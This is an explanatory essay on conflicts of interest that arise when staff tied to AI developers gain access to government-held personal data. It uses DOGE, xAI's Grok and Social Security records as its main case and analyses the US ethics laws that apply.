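# Conflicts of interest when AI developers gain access to state-held personal data

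## Why access to public records creates a conflict for an AI developer

A conflict of interest arises when a person's private stake could influence, or benefit from, how they carry out a public duty. The conflict exists even if the person does nothing wrong. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, need enormous amounts of data, and governments hold records on almost everyone they govern. An official, adviser or contractor who has a stake in such a company and access to those records can serve the company at the public's expense. The problem drew wide attention in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US initiative under Elon Musk, who also owned the AI company xAI, sought access to databases across the federal government.

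### What the state holds

In *Trump Wants to Merge Government Data*, Badger and Frenkel (2025) counted more than 300 fields of personal information in 23 data systems at eight US agencies. The fields include bank account numbers, wages, student debt, medical diagnoses, HIV tests, time in foster care and the answers to login security questions. Much of this information reaches the government without the person doing anything. For example, parents apply for a newborn's social security number, and employers report wages.

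In practice, people can rarely refuse to give the state their personal data. The IRS, the US tax authority, must tell people whether an answer is "voluntary, required to obtain a benefit, or mandatory". Tax returns are mandatory, and people who do not file risk penalties and prosecution. The information in welfare records is mostly required to obtain a benefit. The Social Security Administration's *Income and Eligibility Verification System* reproduces the statute that requires US states to demand a social security number from anyone who applies for unemployment pay, food aid or Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Applicants can refuse, but then they do not get the benefit.

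Under the preamble to the EU's main privacy law, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent*, consent should not justify the use of personal data where there is such an imbalance and one side clearly has more power, with public authorities as the leading example.

The Numident, the US Social Security Administration's master file of social security numbers and the people who hold them, shows why these records are so useful. The agency says an entry can include a person's names, date and place of birth, citizenship, race or ethnicity, and parents' names. The Census Bureau keeps a processed version with one record for every number issued since 1936, according to the National Science Foundation's *BOC Census Numident (CNUM)*. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009) describes how the number became a nearly universal identifier, which means it can also link a person's entries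 in many other databases. The file is not available to the public, according to the catalogue entry for the Social Security Administration's *Numident*, so a company could not simply buy or download a copy.

### An invented agency

Suppose a benefits agency holds 50 million records, each containing a name, social security number, bank account, household income, payment history and the medical notes behind a claim. Its computer system is decades old, and few of the remaining staff understand it. The agency takes on an engineer who is on two years' leave from a frontier AI developer to move everything to a modern system. She will return to the company afterwards, and her shares in it keep vesting (passing into her full ownership in stages) while she is away. She is good at the work and has no plan to misuse anything. At about two kilobytes a record, the whole database is 100 gigabytes and fits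 on a thumb drive.

The employment terms in this fictional example are real. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) covers technology staff who take one to two years of unpaid leave to work for a federal agency while remaining formally employed by their companies and receiving stock. It advises that this arrangement does not, on its face, break the ban on outside pay for government work.

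### What a developer does with data

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. During training, software has the model predict the next word in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of data. Inference means running the finished model on an input, which by itself doesn't change the weights.

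Retrieval is a form of inference in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the question before the model answers. Suppose a caseworker at a state agency wants to know why a claimant's payment fell in March. The software pulls the claimant's file and the model drafts an explanation from it, but the model's weights do not change. If the agency and its supplier then delete the file and every log of the exchange, none of it remains in the model.

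If a developer trains a model on the same file, deleting every copy does not change the model's weights. The weights may still contain parts of some records that others can extract, which researchers call memorisation.

Whether data entered during inference is later used for training depends on what the supplier keeps. In GZERO Media's *Elon Musk’s government takeover is powered by AI*, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, warned that many AI systems add what users enter to their training datasets. In a letter from Rep. Beyer's office (2025), members of the US House of Representatives asked the White House budget office how it was preventing suppliers from doing this with government inputs. When a caseworker asks a model about a claimant's file, the model is performing inference. If the supplier stores the question and the file and includes them in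 a training run six months later, the claimant's record has gone into the model's weights, even though nobody at the agency sent the supplier a dataset.

### Three kinds of gain

The House members' letter raised three possible benefits to Musk's companies: non-public data for training models, knowledge of other firms' government contracts, and an unfair advantage over other sellers of AI. Five specialists in technology and government ethics gave Reuters much the same list in May 2025, in a report that InnovationAus ran as *Musk's DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. Musk, xAI and the White House did not respond to Reuters. Any developer with someone inside an agency could gain in these three ways, and each harms different people.

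The political scientist Allison Stanger argued in *DOGE threat*, an article published by BG Independent Media, that government records are valuable for training AI. She wrote that they follow standard formats, undergo audits and must meet legal requirements for accuracy, and that they cover whole populations over time, including people who never use social media or shop online. The White House has denied that government data is used to train Musk's models.

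Stanger's argument rests on the qualities of the data, but it is far from clear how much the data would improve a general-purpose chatbot. A hundred gigabytes is small compared with what developers already train on, and a model would learn little about language from a column of payment amounts. The advantage looks much stronger for narrower products. A company that wanted to sell a model for predicting disability claims, pricing insurance or spotting fraud would struggle to find a dataset as good as 50 million verified case histories. Rivals who respect the law lose out, but the greater harm is to the claimants, who were compelled to hand over their details for one purpose and cannot take them back.

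An agency's systems also contain information about companies, such as what a rival charges, where its product has failed, or what a regulator is investigating. A developer's engineer who rebuilds those systems might come across a competitor's contract and its list of unresolved faults, and so learn something commercially valuable without opening any claimant's record. Competitors bear most of this harm, but the government may also pay more if a bidder who knows the current price has less reason to undercut it by much.

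Someone who designs an agency's new system learns what its staff need and can shape the system to suit one supplier, giving that supplier an advantage in selling to the agency. Richard Schoenstein, a litigation lawyer, gave a more blatant example in *Elon Musk’s budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a ‘dangerous combination’* (Goldman, 2024), saying that Musk could steer government AI contracts to xAI and press for a crackdown on its competitors. An AI developer's engineer could favor her employer without any ill intent, by choosing the data formats and tools she knows best. Even if the records never leave the agency, taxpayers may then pay more for a worse product, and competing firms may lose a fair chance at the contract.

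### From database to product

Of these gains, training material poses the greatest danger to the people in the records. It depends on a chain of steps, each with its own safeguard.

| Step | What happens at the invented agency | The safeguard that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The engineer receives an account that opens all 50 million records | Conflict-of-interest rules and privacy law limit who gets in, and for what purpose |
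| Copy | Someone exports the records, or a supplier stores them as inputs to its model | Audit logs record who took what, and when |
| Training set | The developer mixes the copy into its other data | Contract terms forbid the use, and a firewall keeps state records away from training staff and systems |
| Weights | A training run adjusts the model on the mixture | Tests for memorisation show what stayed, and machine unlearning tries to remove it |
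| Product | Customers use the finished model | Outside testers look for traces of the database, such as made-up "canary" records that the agency planted in it |

Until the developer copies the records, the agency controls them and can quickly revoke the developer's access. After that, the agency depends on what the developer chooses to disclose, and on what a court can make it disclose, to know how the records are used. Safeguards applied to the model's weights and the product can detect misuse or reduce its harm, but they come too late to prevent it.

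The second form of copying in the table is harder to notice. When an agency uses a developer's hosted model, the agency's logs record ordinary questions from caseworkers, while the company decides on its own computers whether to keep those inputs for training.

### Breaches, surveillance and outsourcing

A data breach is a security failure that can happen without a conflict of interest, though public debate often confuses such conflicts with other concerns about state data. FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (2026) describes how public bodies exposed sensitive information, including assessments of how likely domestic violence was to turn deadly, through dashboards built with Microsoft's Power BI software.

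Surveillance is the state's use of records to watch or pursue people. Badger and Frenkel reported that in April 2025 the IRS agreed to help the Department of Homeland Security use taxpayer data to identify immigrants for deportation. Critics may object to that as strongly as to a conflict of interest, but the beneficiary was another arm of government.

Outsourcing is lawful and routine. The IRS, for instance, may share tax information with contractors for tax administration. A contractor that runs the system and keeps none of the data gains only its agreed fee. Outsourcing moves closer to a conflict of interest when the contractor also trains models. Whether it may reuse the data depends mainly on its contract. *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) covers a dispute of this general type in Massachusetts, where officials gave assurances about residents' data passing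 through an AI assistant but advocates remained worried.

A conflict of interest can exist without any leak, spying or misuse. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became chair of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 while he was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company. When criticized over another advisory post, at the Pentagon, he said that screening of his emails and briefings kept him from seeing any business between Google and the Defense Department. The conflict was reason enough for the screening, and nobody first had to show that Schmidt had abused his position. Some people do abuse their access. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, cites a police officer who agreed to search a law enforcement database in exchange for $5,000.

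### The case for letting developers' staff in

Governments have good reasons to want people like the invented engineer. Scott Kupor, director of the US government's human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), described the main ones to Rogelberg (2026) in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*. Half of federal workers are within ten years of retirement age, and only 7% are entry-level, compared with more than 20% in the wider US workforce. Kupor did not dismiss the danger of conflicts, but he argued that officials too often let "some modicum of risk" outweigh a large benefit.

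His main remedy is the Tech Force, which brings technologists into agencies for about two years and whose partner companies include OpenAI and xAI. It had about 500 engineers at work by November 2026, against a goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Most joined early in their careers. An OPM spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) that the leave arrangement is mainly for the 100 or more managers the government is recruiting from partner companies. The Justice Department's opinion quotes President Kennedy, who warned in 1961 that overly strict ethics laws would make it needlessly hard to recruit qualified people.

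Critics reply that the administration partly caused the shortage by pushing out more than 20,000 technologists before it began recruiting from industry. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his day.

Fraud detection is the other main argument for broad access. Musk has said that fraudsters exploit computer systems that "don't talk to each other", so that one agency pays a person whose IRS records show an income too high to qualify. The problem is real, and Congress dealt with part of it long ago. The statute that requires applicants to give their social security numbers also requires states to check their claims against wage and tax data, but it limits each exchange to what the programme needs and directs states to concentrate on the checks most likely to catch errors. Representative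 Jamie Raskin said in 2025 that the administration had not shown a single case in which finding fraud required access to everybody's data. The fraud argument therefore justifies matching records for a defined purpose, but it is a much weaker justification for giving one person the whole database.

Kupor said that OPM would not put Tech Force members who came from the private sector in a position to make purchasing decisions, and OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that members would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their own company. Both protections address the risk that a company gains a sales advantage, and recusal also gives some protection against the use of inside knowledge. Neither does much to keep records from being used as training material. An engineer who moves a claims database to a new system is, on paper, doing an IT project with no bearing on her employer,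 so she would have nothing to recuse herself from. Copying a table involves no purchase, so the limit on purchasing decisions would not apply either.

Much therefore depends on whether the job requires real records. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that OPM had illegally shared employee records with DOGE, and found that the government had given no credible reason why modernising the agency required personal information, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The invented engineer could write and test most of the new system on made-up records, but someone eventually has to move the real records and investigate payment discrepancies. The agency could reserve that work for its permanent staff, but it hired her because too few of them still understand the old system.

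## DOGE, xAI and US federal databases

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025. According to *DOGE* (2026), a report by Congress's audit body, GAO, he directed agency heads to give the U.S. DOGE Service, an office within the Executive Office of the President, access to all their unclassified records and computer systems. Tax, benefit and health records are generally unclassified, so the exception for classified systems covered very little personal data. Agencies also had their own DOGE teams, whose members were on the agency's staff or on loan to it.

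Nobody disputes that these teams had access to the databases, but there is disagreement about what they did there, whether any records left government systems, and whether Musk's companies gained from it. The government has admitted errors in court on some of these points, while the only evidence on others is claims by a whistleblower or an unnamed source, which the accused deny.

### Staff from Musk's companies

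Musk led DOGE as a special government employee, a temporary appointment that allowed him to keep his outside businesses, including xAI. Some members of the DOGE team at the Social Security Administration had worked for those businesses. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), a complaint on behalf of the agency's chief data officer at the time, describes their backgrounds, mostly from press reports. Edward Coristine, a 19-year-old programmer, had interned at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Aram Moghaddassi had worked at Neuralink and at X, the social media platform on which Musk launched xAI. In June 2025 Moghaddassi became the agency's chief information officer, in charge of its technology.

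Musk left Washington in May 2025, but much of his team stayed. Hager (2025) reported in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that key members moved into permanent jobs at the Social Security Administration, including its top technology posts.

A former job is weaker evidence of a conflict than a current salary or unsold shares. There is one report of a current tie. In the April 2025 letter from Rep. Beyer's office, House members cited a press report that a DOGE staffer was also working for SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The staffer had reportedly built an AI assistant for DOGE colleagues that ran on an xAI model.

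### Grok and government data

That assistant used Grok-2, a version of xAI's chatbot model, and the staffer reportedly hosted it on a personal website. Anything colleagues typed into it would have left federal systems and gone to the staffer's site, and also to xAI if the tool called the company's own service. What they typed is not publicly known. The House members asked the White House budget office whether DOGE had used xAI's models at all, and whether Musk or DOGE staff had trained Grok or any other outside model on nonpublic government datasets.

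The members' letter also covered other companies' models. DOGE reportedly used a chatbot called GSAi, built on models from Anthropic and Meta, and planned to have it analyse contract data. Neither company's owner was running DOGE, so the risk that the developer would profit was smaller. The members still saw a conflict, because Musk's teams could read about other firms' contracts while SpaceX was competing for government work. They also cited a report that DOGE had fed Education Department data, including personal details of people who manage grants, into an AI system.

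The main account of Grok in government is Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025; full text published by InnovationAus), which relies on three unnamed sources. One, who knew about DOGE's activities, said the team had a customised version of Grok that staff used to answer questions, prepare reports and analyse data. The other two said DOGE staff had also told officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to use Grok, although the department had not approved it.

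A DHS spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees towards any particular tool, and did not answer further questions. The denial did not address the claim that DOGE was using a customised Grok for its own work, on which Musk, xAI and the White House gave Reuters no comment.

Reuters could not find out which data DOGE had given the tool or how DOGE had set it up, and the conflict-of-interest question depends on both. If DOGE only wrote standing instructions for Grok or connected it to a store of documents, the model's weights did not change. If DOGE fine-tuned it on government files, the model could have retained traces of them. Even without fine-tuning, xAI could have kept the questions and documents if the system ran on xAI's computers. xAI stated on its website at the time that it might monitor Grok users for "specific business purposes".

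Two of the sources said that if DHS had officially given its staff access to Grok, the government would have had to pay Musk's company. Reuters could not establish whether it ever did. The ethics lawyer Richard Painter said that Musk could break the criminal conflict-of-interest law by personally taking part in such a decision, but that staff who promoted Grok on their own initiative to please him would not have broken it. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Defense Department to keep its AI contracts open to competition, Reuters reported in *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*.

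Two of the sources also said that DHS shut off all commercial AI tools, including ChatGPT, in May 2025, after it suspected workers of using them improperly with sensitive data. If the suspicion was correct, federal records may have reached several AI companies through carelessness, without any conflict of interest.

xAI has since changed hands. SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring the company, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported. SpaceX then listed on the stock market on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In early 2025 a SpaceX employee who built a government tool on Grok was using the product of a separate company with the same owner. Today the same employee's SpaceX shares would include a stake in Grok itself, and so would the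 shares of any official or contractor who had bought some.

### What the government admitted

The best evidence about DOGE's handling of records comes from a lawsuit unrelated to AI. Unions sued the Social Security Administration in February 2025 to keep DOGE out of its systems, and on 20 March a federal judge in Maryland limited the team's access with a temporary restraining order. In June the Supreme Court allowed DOGE to regain access. During the case, agency officials made sworn statements about what the team could see and what it was doing.

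On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record", which Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions, forwarded to the appeals court. The agency had reviewed records it obtained from October 2025 onwards and found that the DOGE team might have broken agency policies, the court's order or both. These admissions are hard to dismiss because they go against the government's own interest, but they come from the agency's review of itself. The Justice Department's lawyers noted that they were passing on what the agency had told them and that the review was still going on.

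The first correction concerns the day the team's access ended. The acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, had sworn that by Monday, 24 March 2025, the agency had revoked the team's access to personal information. In fact, one member searched the agency's copy of the Numident that morning, four days after the judge's order, with the last search at about 9:30. The agency cut off access at about noon, before it filed Dudek's statement.

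Some access also resumed. On 26 March the agency gave one member access to ten sets of tables containing personal information, then withdrew it on 2 April. The agency said the person never used it. Another member had access from 9 April to 11 June to a call-centre account that could display personal information, and the agency does not know whether the person looked at any. The agency also listed systems it had left out of its earlier statement to the court, including staff records, a shared workspace and a data visualisation tool that could connect to other sources.

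On 3 March 2025, before the court's order, a DOGE team member emailed the encrypted file to DHS and copied in Steve Davis, then a senior adviser in DOGE's central organisation, and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Department of Labor. The agency believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Its technology staff cannot open the file, so it is relying on the wording of the email and on what it had approved for release to DHS. It also does not know whether either of the people copied in received the password. The agency still maintains that DOGE's central office never had access to its systems. That may be accurate, but a member of that office did receive a file that apparently came from those systems.

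In March 2025 a political advocacy group asked two members of the team to analyse state voter rolls that it had acquired. The group wanted to find evidence of fraud and overturn election results in some states. One of them signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group as an agency employee and sent it back on 24 March. The agreement never went through the agency's normal review of data exchanges, and the agency has found no evidence that anyone outside the team knew of it. The agency discovered the agreement in November 2025 and referred two possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees, to the Office of Special Counsel.

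Emails suggest that the group might have wanted the team to match Social Security data against the voter rolls, but the agency said it had not yet seen evidence that anyone shared such data. An official used his public position to make a private arrangement over data, and his employer did not notice for about eight months. The case did not involve AI, but an agreement to supply data to an AI developer could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

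According to the last correction, team members shared data from 7 to 17 March 2025 through links on Cloudflare, an outside internet company that the agency had not approved to store its data. The agency learned of this only during its later review. It cannot determine exactly what the team shared or whether the data are still on Cloudflare's server.

The agency's chief information officer at the time, Michael Russo, had told the court that safeguards kept private servers from being integrated with the agency's systems and that the agency monitored its network continuously. The agency still stands by that statement, which may be right in a narrow sense because posting files through a link is different from connecting a server to the network. But the monitoring did not alert the agency to ten days of sharing on an outside service.

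### The cloud copy of the Numident

In an August 2025 complaint about later events, Borges alleged that DOGE members, under Moghaddassi's authority, had created a live copy of the whole Numident in a cloud environment without independent security oversight. He supplied documents showing that John Solly, a software engineer on the DOGE team, had raised the idea of the copy. The Numident holds records on more than 300 million living Americans and many who have died.

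The agency denied wrongdoing and said that the data was stored in a secure environment "walled off from the internet". This addresses the risk of outside hackers, but Borges was at least as worried about insiders. He said that the agency apparently had no way to track who was opening the copy or had opened it before. If he is right, the agency could not use its records to show that nobody had exported the file.

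Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security Committee reported that the agency's internal assessment had put the chance of a breach with a "catastrophic adverse effect" at between 35 and 65 percent. This wide range is a rough judgement of what might happen to the copy, and does not show that a breach took place. Borges resigned within days of filing his complaint, saying that the agency's actions against him had made it impossible to do his job legally and ethically.

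The government's January filing supports Borges's allegations only indirectly, by showing that the team had already put data where the agency could not track it. The filing covers the team's use of Cloudflare in March 2025, while Borges's complaint was about a cloud copy that staff discussed that summer, and the government did not mention his complaint. Some accounts go too far by treating the filing as proof that he was right. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026), for example, says the filing "seemingly confirmed" his allegations.

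### The thumb-drive allegation

The most serious accusation became public in March 2026, in The Washington Post's *Whistleblower claims ex-DOGE member says he took Social Security data* (2026). On 9 January, an anonymous whistleblower had complained to the Social Security Administration's inspector general about a former DOGE engineer who had left the agency and joined a government contractor in October 2025. The engineer had allegedly told several co-workers that he had the Numident and a second database, covering people who have died, and that at least one of the databases was on a thumb drive.

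According to the whistleblower, he wanted help moving the data to his personal computer so he could "sanitize" it by removing personal details before using it at the company. He allegedly told a colleague who refused to help that he expected a presidential pardon if his actions turned out to be illegal. He also allegedly claimed to have kept his agency computer and "God-level" access to the agency's systems. The whistleblower did not allege that he succeeded in uploading the data to the company.

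The Post did not name the engineer or the firm, because it had not confirmed the accusations. WIRED named both in Elliott and Kelly's *John Solly Is the DOGE Operative Accused of Planning to Take Social Security Data*, which identified Solly as the engineer from Borges's complaint and his employer as Leidos, an IT contractor that has worked for the agency since at least 2010 and holds a contract there worth up to $1.5 billion.

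All three parties deny it. Solly's lawyer said Solly never shared, accessed or viewed personal information held by the agency, and called the allegations false and slanderous. Leidos said it had interviewed employees and used digital forensics and found no sign that the data were ever on its networks. It added that Solly had never plugged a storage device into his company laptop. The agency said the allegation came from a single anonymous source and was untrue. An agency official told the Post that the engineer had lost his access and handed in his laptop when he left.

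These denials vary in strength. Leidos made a specific check that an outsider could repeat, and it counts against the data having reached the company. It doesn't cover a thumb drive at home or a personal computer, where the whistleblower said the data were. Solly's lawyer claimed more broadly that his client had not even viewed personal records. The Post reported that the engineer had approved access to Social Security data during his time at DOGE, and Solly's résumé mentioned work on cleaning up the death records. Approved access doesn't prove that he opened the database, but the agency's logs should be able to show whether he did. All three parties have an interest in the allegation being false, including the agency, which had let DOGE in.

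The inspector general told congressional committees on 6 March that it was reviewing the complaint. It gave no details, saying that they might jeopardise an investigation or discourage other anonymous complainants (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, 2026, *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*). By early December 2026 the inspector general had published no findings, so the allegation remains unproven.

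Borges told Fowler and colleagues that such a loss, if it had happened, could force the country to consider redesigning its whole identity system. People cannot change their birthplace or parents the way they can change a stolen password.

Leidos is not a frontier developer, and nobody has accused Solly of planning to train a general-purpose model, but others could follow the alleged route. An engineer with lawful access leaves for a private firm, takes a copy of the data and removes the names before using it commercially. If that firm were a model developer, the sanitised records could go into a training set, where nobody would easily recognise their source.

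### Did anyone train a model on the records?

Nothing in the government's filing, the two whistleblower complaints or the Reuters report shows that anyone trained Grok, or any other commercial model, on federal records. The House members asked the White House about the possibility, and the experts who spoke to Reuters said the arrangement could allow it. Borges's complaint includes the claim that DOGE "could be seeking" the data to train AI, but it cites an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and offers no evidence of its own.

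| Episode | Status | Did records leave the agency's systems? | Known link to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant built on Grok-2 | Press report, cited by House members | Unknown | xAI's model |
| Customised Grok | Alleged by an unnamed source | Unknown | xAI's model |
| Encrypted file, March 2025 | Admitted | Yes, by email to DHS and two DOGE affiliates | None |
| Cloudflare links, March 2025 | Admitted | Yes, but the agency cannot tell which data | None |
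| Cloud copy of the Numident | Alleged, with some supporting documents; agency says the data were secure | No evidence that they did | None |
| Thumb drive | Alleged; denied by the engineer, the firm and the agency | Alleged | None |

The episodes in which records certainly left federal databases have no known connection to an AI company. The two episodes involving xAI's model come from press reports, and it is unclear what data DOGE used in either. The claim that xAI trained on Social Security files combines these two sets of episodes, but no public evidence connects them.

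The lack of evidence does not prove that nothing happened. The agency cannot say what went through Cloudflare, and according to Borges, nobody was tracking who opened the cloud copy. To settle the matter, an investigator would need two sets of records that are not public: the logs of the customised Grok, showing what DOGE put into it and where the inputs went, and xAI's documentation of what its training data contained.

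If federal records did reach a training set, they probably got there without anyone planning it or copying files to a thumb drive. The Numident would do little for a general chatbot, so it is easier to imagine staff pasting documents into a hosted chatbot whose operator kept the inputs for training.

### Inquiries and lawsuits in 2026

Most of the pressure for answers has come from congressional Democrats, who cannot issue subpoenas on their own because they are in the minority. On 9 March Garcia (2026), the top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked the acting inspector general, among other questions, whether DOGE broke federal law by copying the Numident to the cloud. Garcia (2026) wrote separately to Steve Davis, the adviser who had received the encrypted file, about the agency's admissions. Garcia also asked former DOGE staff at the agency to contact the committee.

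FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026) describes a letter of complaint that Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden sent in July to the commissioner, Frank Bisignano. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, Bisignano had promised a full review of the agency's databases. The senators asked about the review that November, and in January he assured them that the agency's systems and data were secure. The Justice Department filed its corrections within days. The senators had also asked about another whistleblower's claim, made in June, that DOGE had planned to add 2.7 million people to the agency's death records to trigger immigration enforcement. They said he never answered.

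DOGE's temporary organisation closed on 4 July 2026, as the original order required, but GAO noted that the wider DOGE Service and the teams inside agencies could continue. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that GAO auditors had reviewed six agencies and could not establish how much access DOGE had had or whether staff had followed security rules. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

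Outside groups have used the Freedom of Information Act to seek federal records. Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents the unions, sued for documents about the voter agreement. The agency has never publicly identified the advocacy group that signed the agreement, according to Democracy Docket's *Lawsuit targets records on secret DOGE voter data agreement*.

The newest case relates more directly to the missing databases. American Oversight sued the Social Security Administration on 11 November 2026 over nonresponses to three FOIA requests, according to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (2026). In the first, from October 2025, it asked for emails from senior officials and DOGE members, including Bisignano, Moghaddassi, Borges and Solly, about the Numident, cloud systems and risk assessments. In the other two, from April 2026, it asked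 for emails and texts that mentioned thumb drives, personal devices, "god-level" access, Leidos or pardons.

The agency had produced nothing in response to any of the requests, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026). It refused to confirm or deny that it had any records matching the request for Solly's communications. US agencies often give this answer when acknowledging a record would itself reveal something protected, such as an investigation or a person's private affairs, so the refusal is not evidence for or against him.

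## Conflict-of-interest rules for officials and contractors

The main US law on conflicts of interest might not apply to an official who took federal records for an AI developer. Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for officials to work on government business in which they have a financial stake. It works well against an official who steers a contract to a company, but it is much harder to apply to one who copies a database, because copying need not involve any government decision.

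### The criminal statute, element by element

The conflict-of-interest statute in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime for an executive branch officer or employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract, claim or investigation, if they know that they, or someone whose interests the law treats as theirs, have a financial interest in it. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, reads the statute as requiring that the matter have a direct and predictable effect on that interest.

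Suppose the invented benefits agency wants an AI assistant for its caseworkers and asks the engineer on leave from a frontier developer to compare three products, including her employer's.

The conflict-of-interest statute covers agency staff, including an employee who writes a memo ranking three products for a contract. She takes part in the contract even if she does not sign it, because recommendations and advice count as participation. The contract is a "particular matter" because it focuses on specific people or an identifiable group of them, unlike a government-wide policy on password length.

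The official's financial interest includes her shares that are still vesting. Even if she held none, the Office of Government Ethics treats an outside employer's financial interests as the official's own, and unpaid leave does not end her employment. Resigning would not solve the problem if the company had promised to take her back, because the statute also covers arrangements for a future job.

The remaining element, effect, requires a close causal link between the matter and the official's financial interest, according to the ethics office's explainer, *18 U.S.C. § 208*. Winning the contract would bring her employer revenue, so the link is clear. If she writes the memo, she breaks the law even if her employer's product is the best of the three. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the violation is wilful.

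A less direct favour is harder to prosecute. Suppose she only chooses the data formats for the new system, and they happen to suit her employer when the agency buys an assistant a year later. The benefit depends on whether the agency buys anything and who bids, so a court might find it too speculative.

### Copying the data

Now suppose the engineer has no say over purchases. During the two years she spends moving the 50 million records to the new system, she gives her employer a copy of them.

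She is still an official, and she takes part in the migration personally and substantially. But her employer, the developer, has no financial interest in how the migration goes, because it earns the same whether the agency finishes on time or abandons the project. The developer gains from the copy of the database, which is not a contract, a claim or a decision by the agency. Each claimant's case in the database is a particular matter, but the developer has no stake in whether any claimant gets paid.

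A prosecutor could argue that handling valuable data for an agency counts as taking part under section 208, because the statute's list of ways to take part ends with "or otherwise". That reading seems too broad. The Supreme Court has warned against reading the neighbouring ban on outside pay too broadly, as the Justice Department noted in its opinion on technology staff, and a defence lawyer would surely make the same argument about section 208.

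Section 208 does apply if she asks for the data openly. If the agency considered an agreement to share its records with the developer, that agreement would be a particular matter in which her employer had an obvious stake, and recommending it would be a crime. The section may not apply if she simply takes the data, but other criminal laws on theft of government property and disclosure of records may.

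### The nonpublic-information rule

An ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.703, fits the copying much better. As reproduced in LegalFix's *Use of nonpublic information*, it forbids employees to allow the improper use of nonpublic information to further their own private interest "or that of another". Nonpublic information is anything an employee learns through the job and knows, or should know, has not been made available to the general public. This includes information that agencies routinely withhold from freedom-of-information requests, such as personal benefit files. The ban covers the engineer's copy without any need to identify a contract or a particular matter.

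The rule has a weaker penalty because breaking it is misconduct but not in itself a crime. The agency can discipline or dismiss her, but that matters less to someone who plans to leave in two years anyway. The rule also applies only to employees. If the allegation about the thumb drive of Social Security data is true, the rule would cover what the engineer did while he worked for the agency, but not what he did with the data at his next job.

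It is also poorly suited to careless use of a chatbot. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's file into a hosted model, unaware that the supplier keeps inputs for training, has not knowingly disclosed anything to help the supplier, even though the supplier benefits.

### Recusal, divestment, waivers and disclosure

Officials with a conflict usually recuse themselves, meaning they take no part in the matter. That works for purchases, but the engineer has nothing to recuse herself from in her migration work.

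Divestment means selling the asset that creates the conflict. The engineer can't sell unvested shares because she doesn't own them yet. She could only give them up, along with the job that makes them vest. Even if she did that and sold all her other shares, the conflict would remain if she had an arrangement to return to the company.

An official can also get a waiver if the person responsible for the appointment decides in writing, in advance and after full disclosure, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. A separate waiver covers temporary experts on advisory committees when the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can ask an agency for a copy of a waiver, although the agency may withhold some details. In July 2024 the Office of Government Ethics announced a plan to list people who receive the first kind of waiver in its public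 database.

Waivers depend on someone knowing about the interest, so many officials must report their finances. Senior officials file public reports, while many others file confidential ones that only the government sees. Such a report would show the engineer's shares in the developer but not which tables she opened.

After she leaves government, the rules mostly restrict what she may say to her former colleagues. She may never represent her company before the government on a contract she worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials face a broader limit on lobbying their old agency, which lasts one year for most and two for the highest-ranking, such as cabinet secretaries. The FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, tells technologists considering jobs there that these rules do not stop them from later working for companies involved in the matters they handled.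 The engineer can therefore return to the developer and immediately work on a product for the benefits market. She may use what she remembers about the agency, as long as she does not disclose or misuse protected information.

### Special government employees

Musk led DOGE as a special government employee, and many people took this to mean that the ethics rules did not apply to him. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit report on DOGE's access to Treasury payment systems, may have added to the confusion. A table note in the report states that special government employee positions are "not subject to certain federal ethics requirements", while the other temporary staff in the table are subject to federal ethics requirements.

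The first statement is correct, but only because of the word "certain". Section 208 names special government employees in its text, so the main criminal law applies to them in full. The ethics regulations also define them as employees, so the ban on misusing nonpublic information applies to them too. The second statement would be wrong if read alone.

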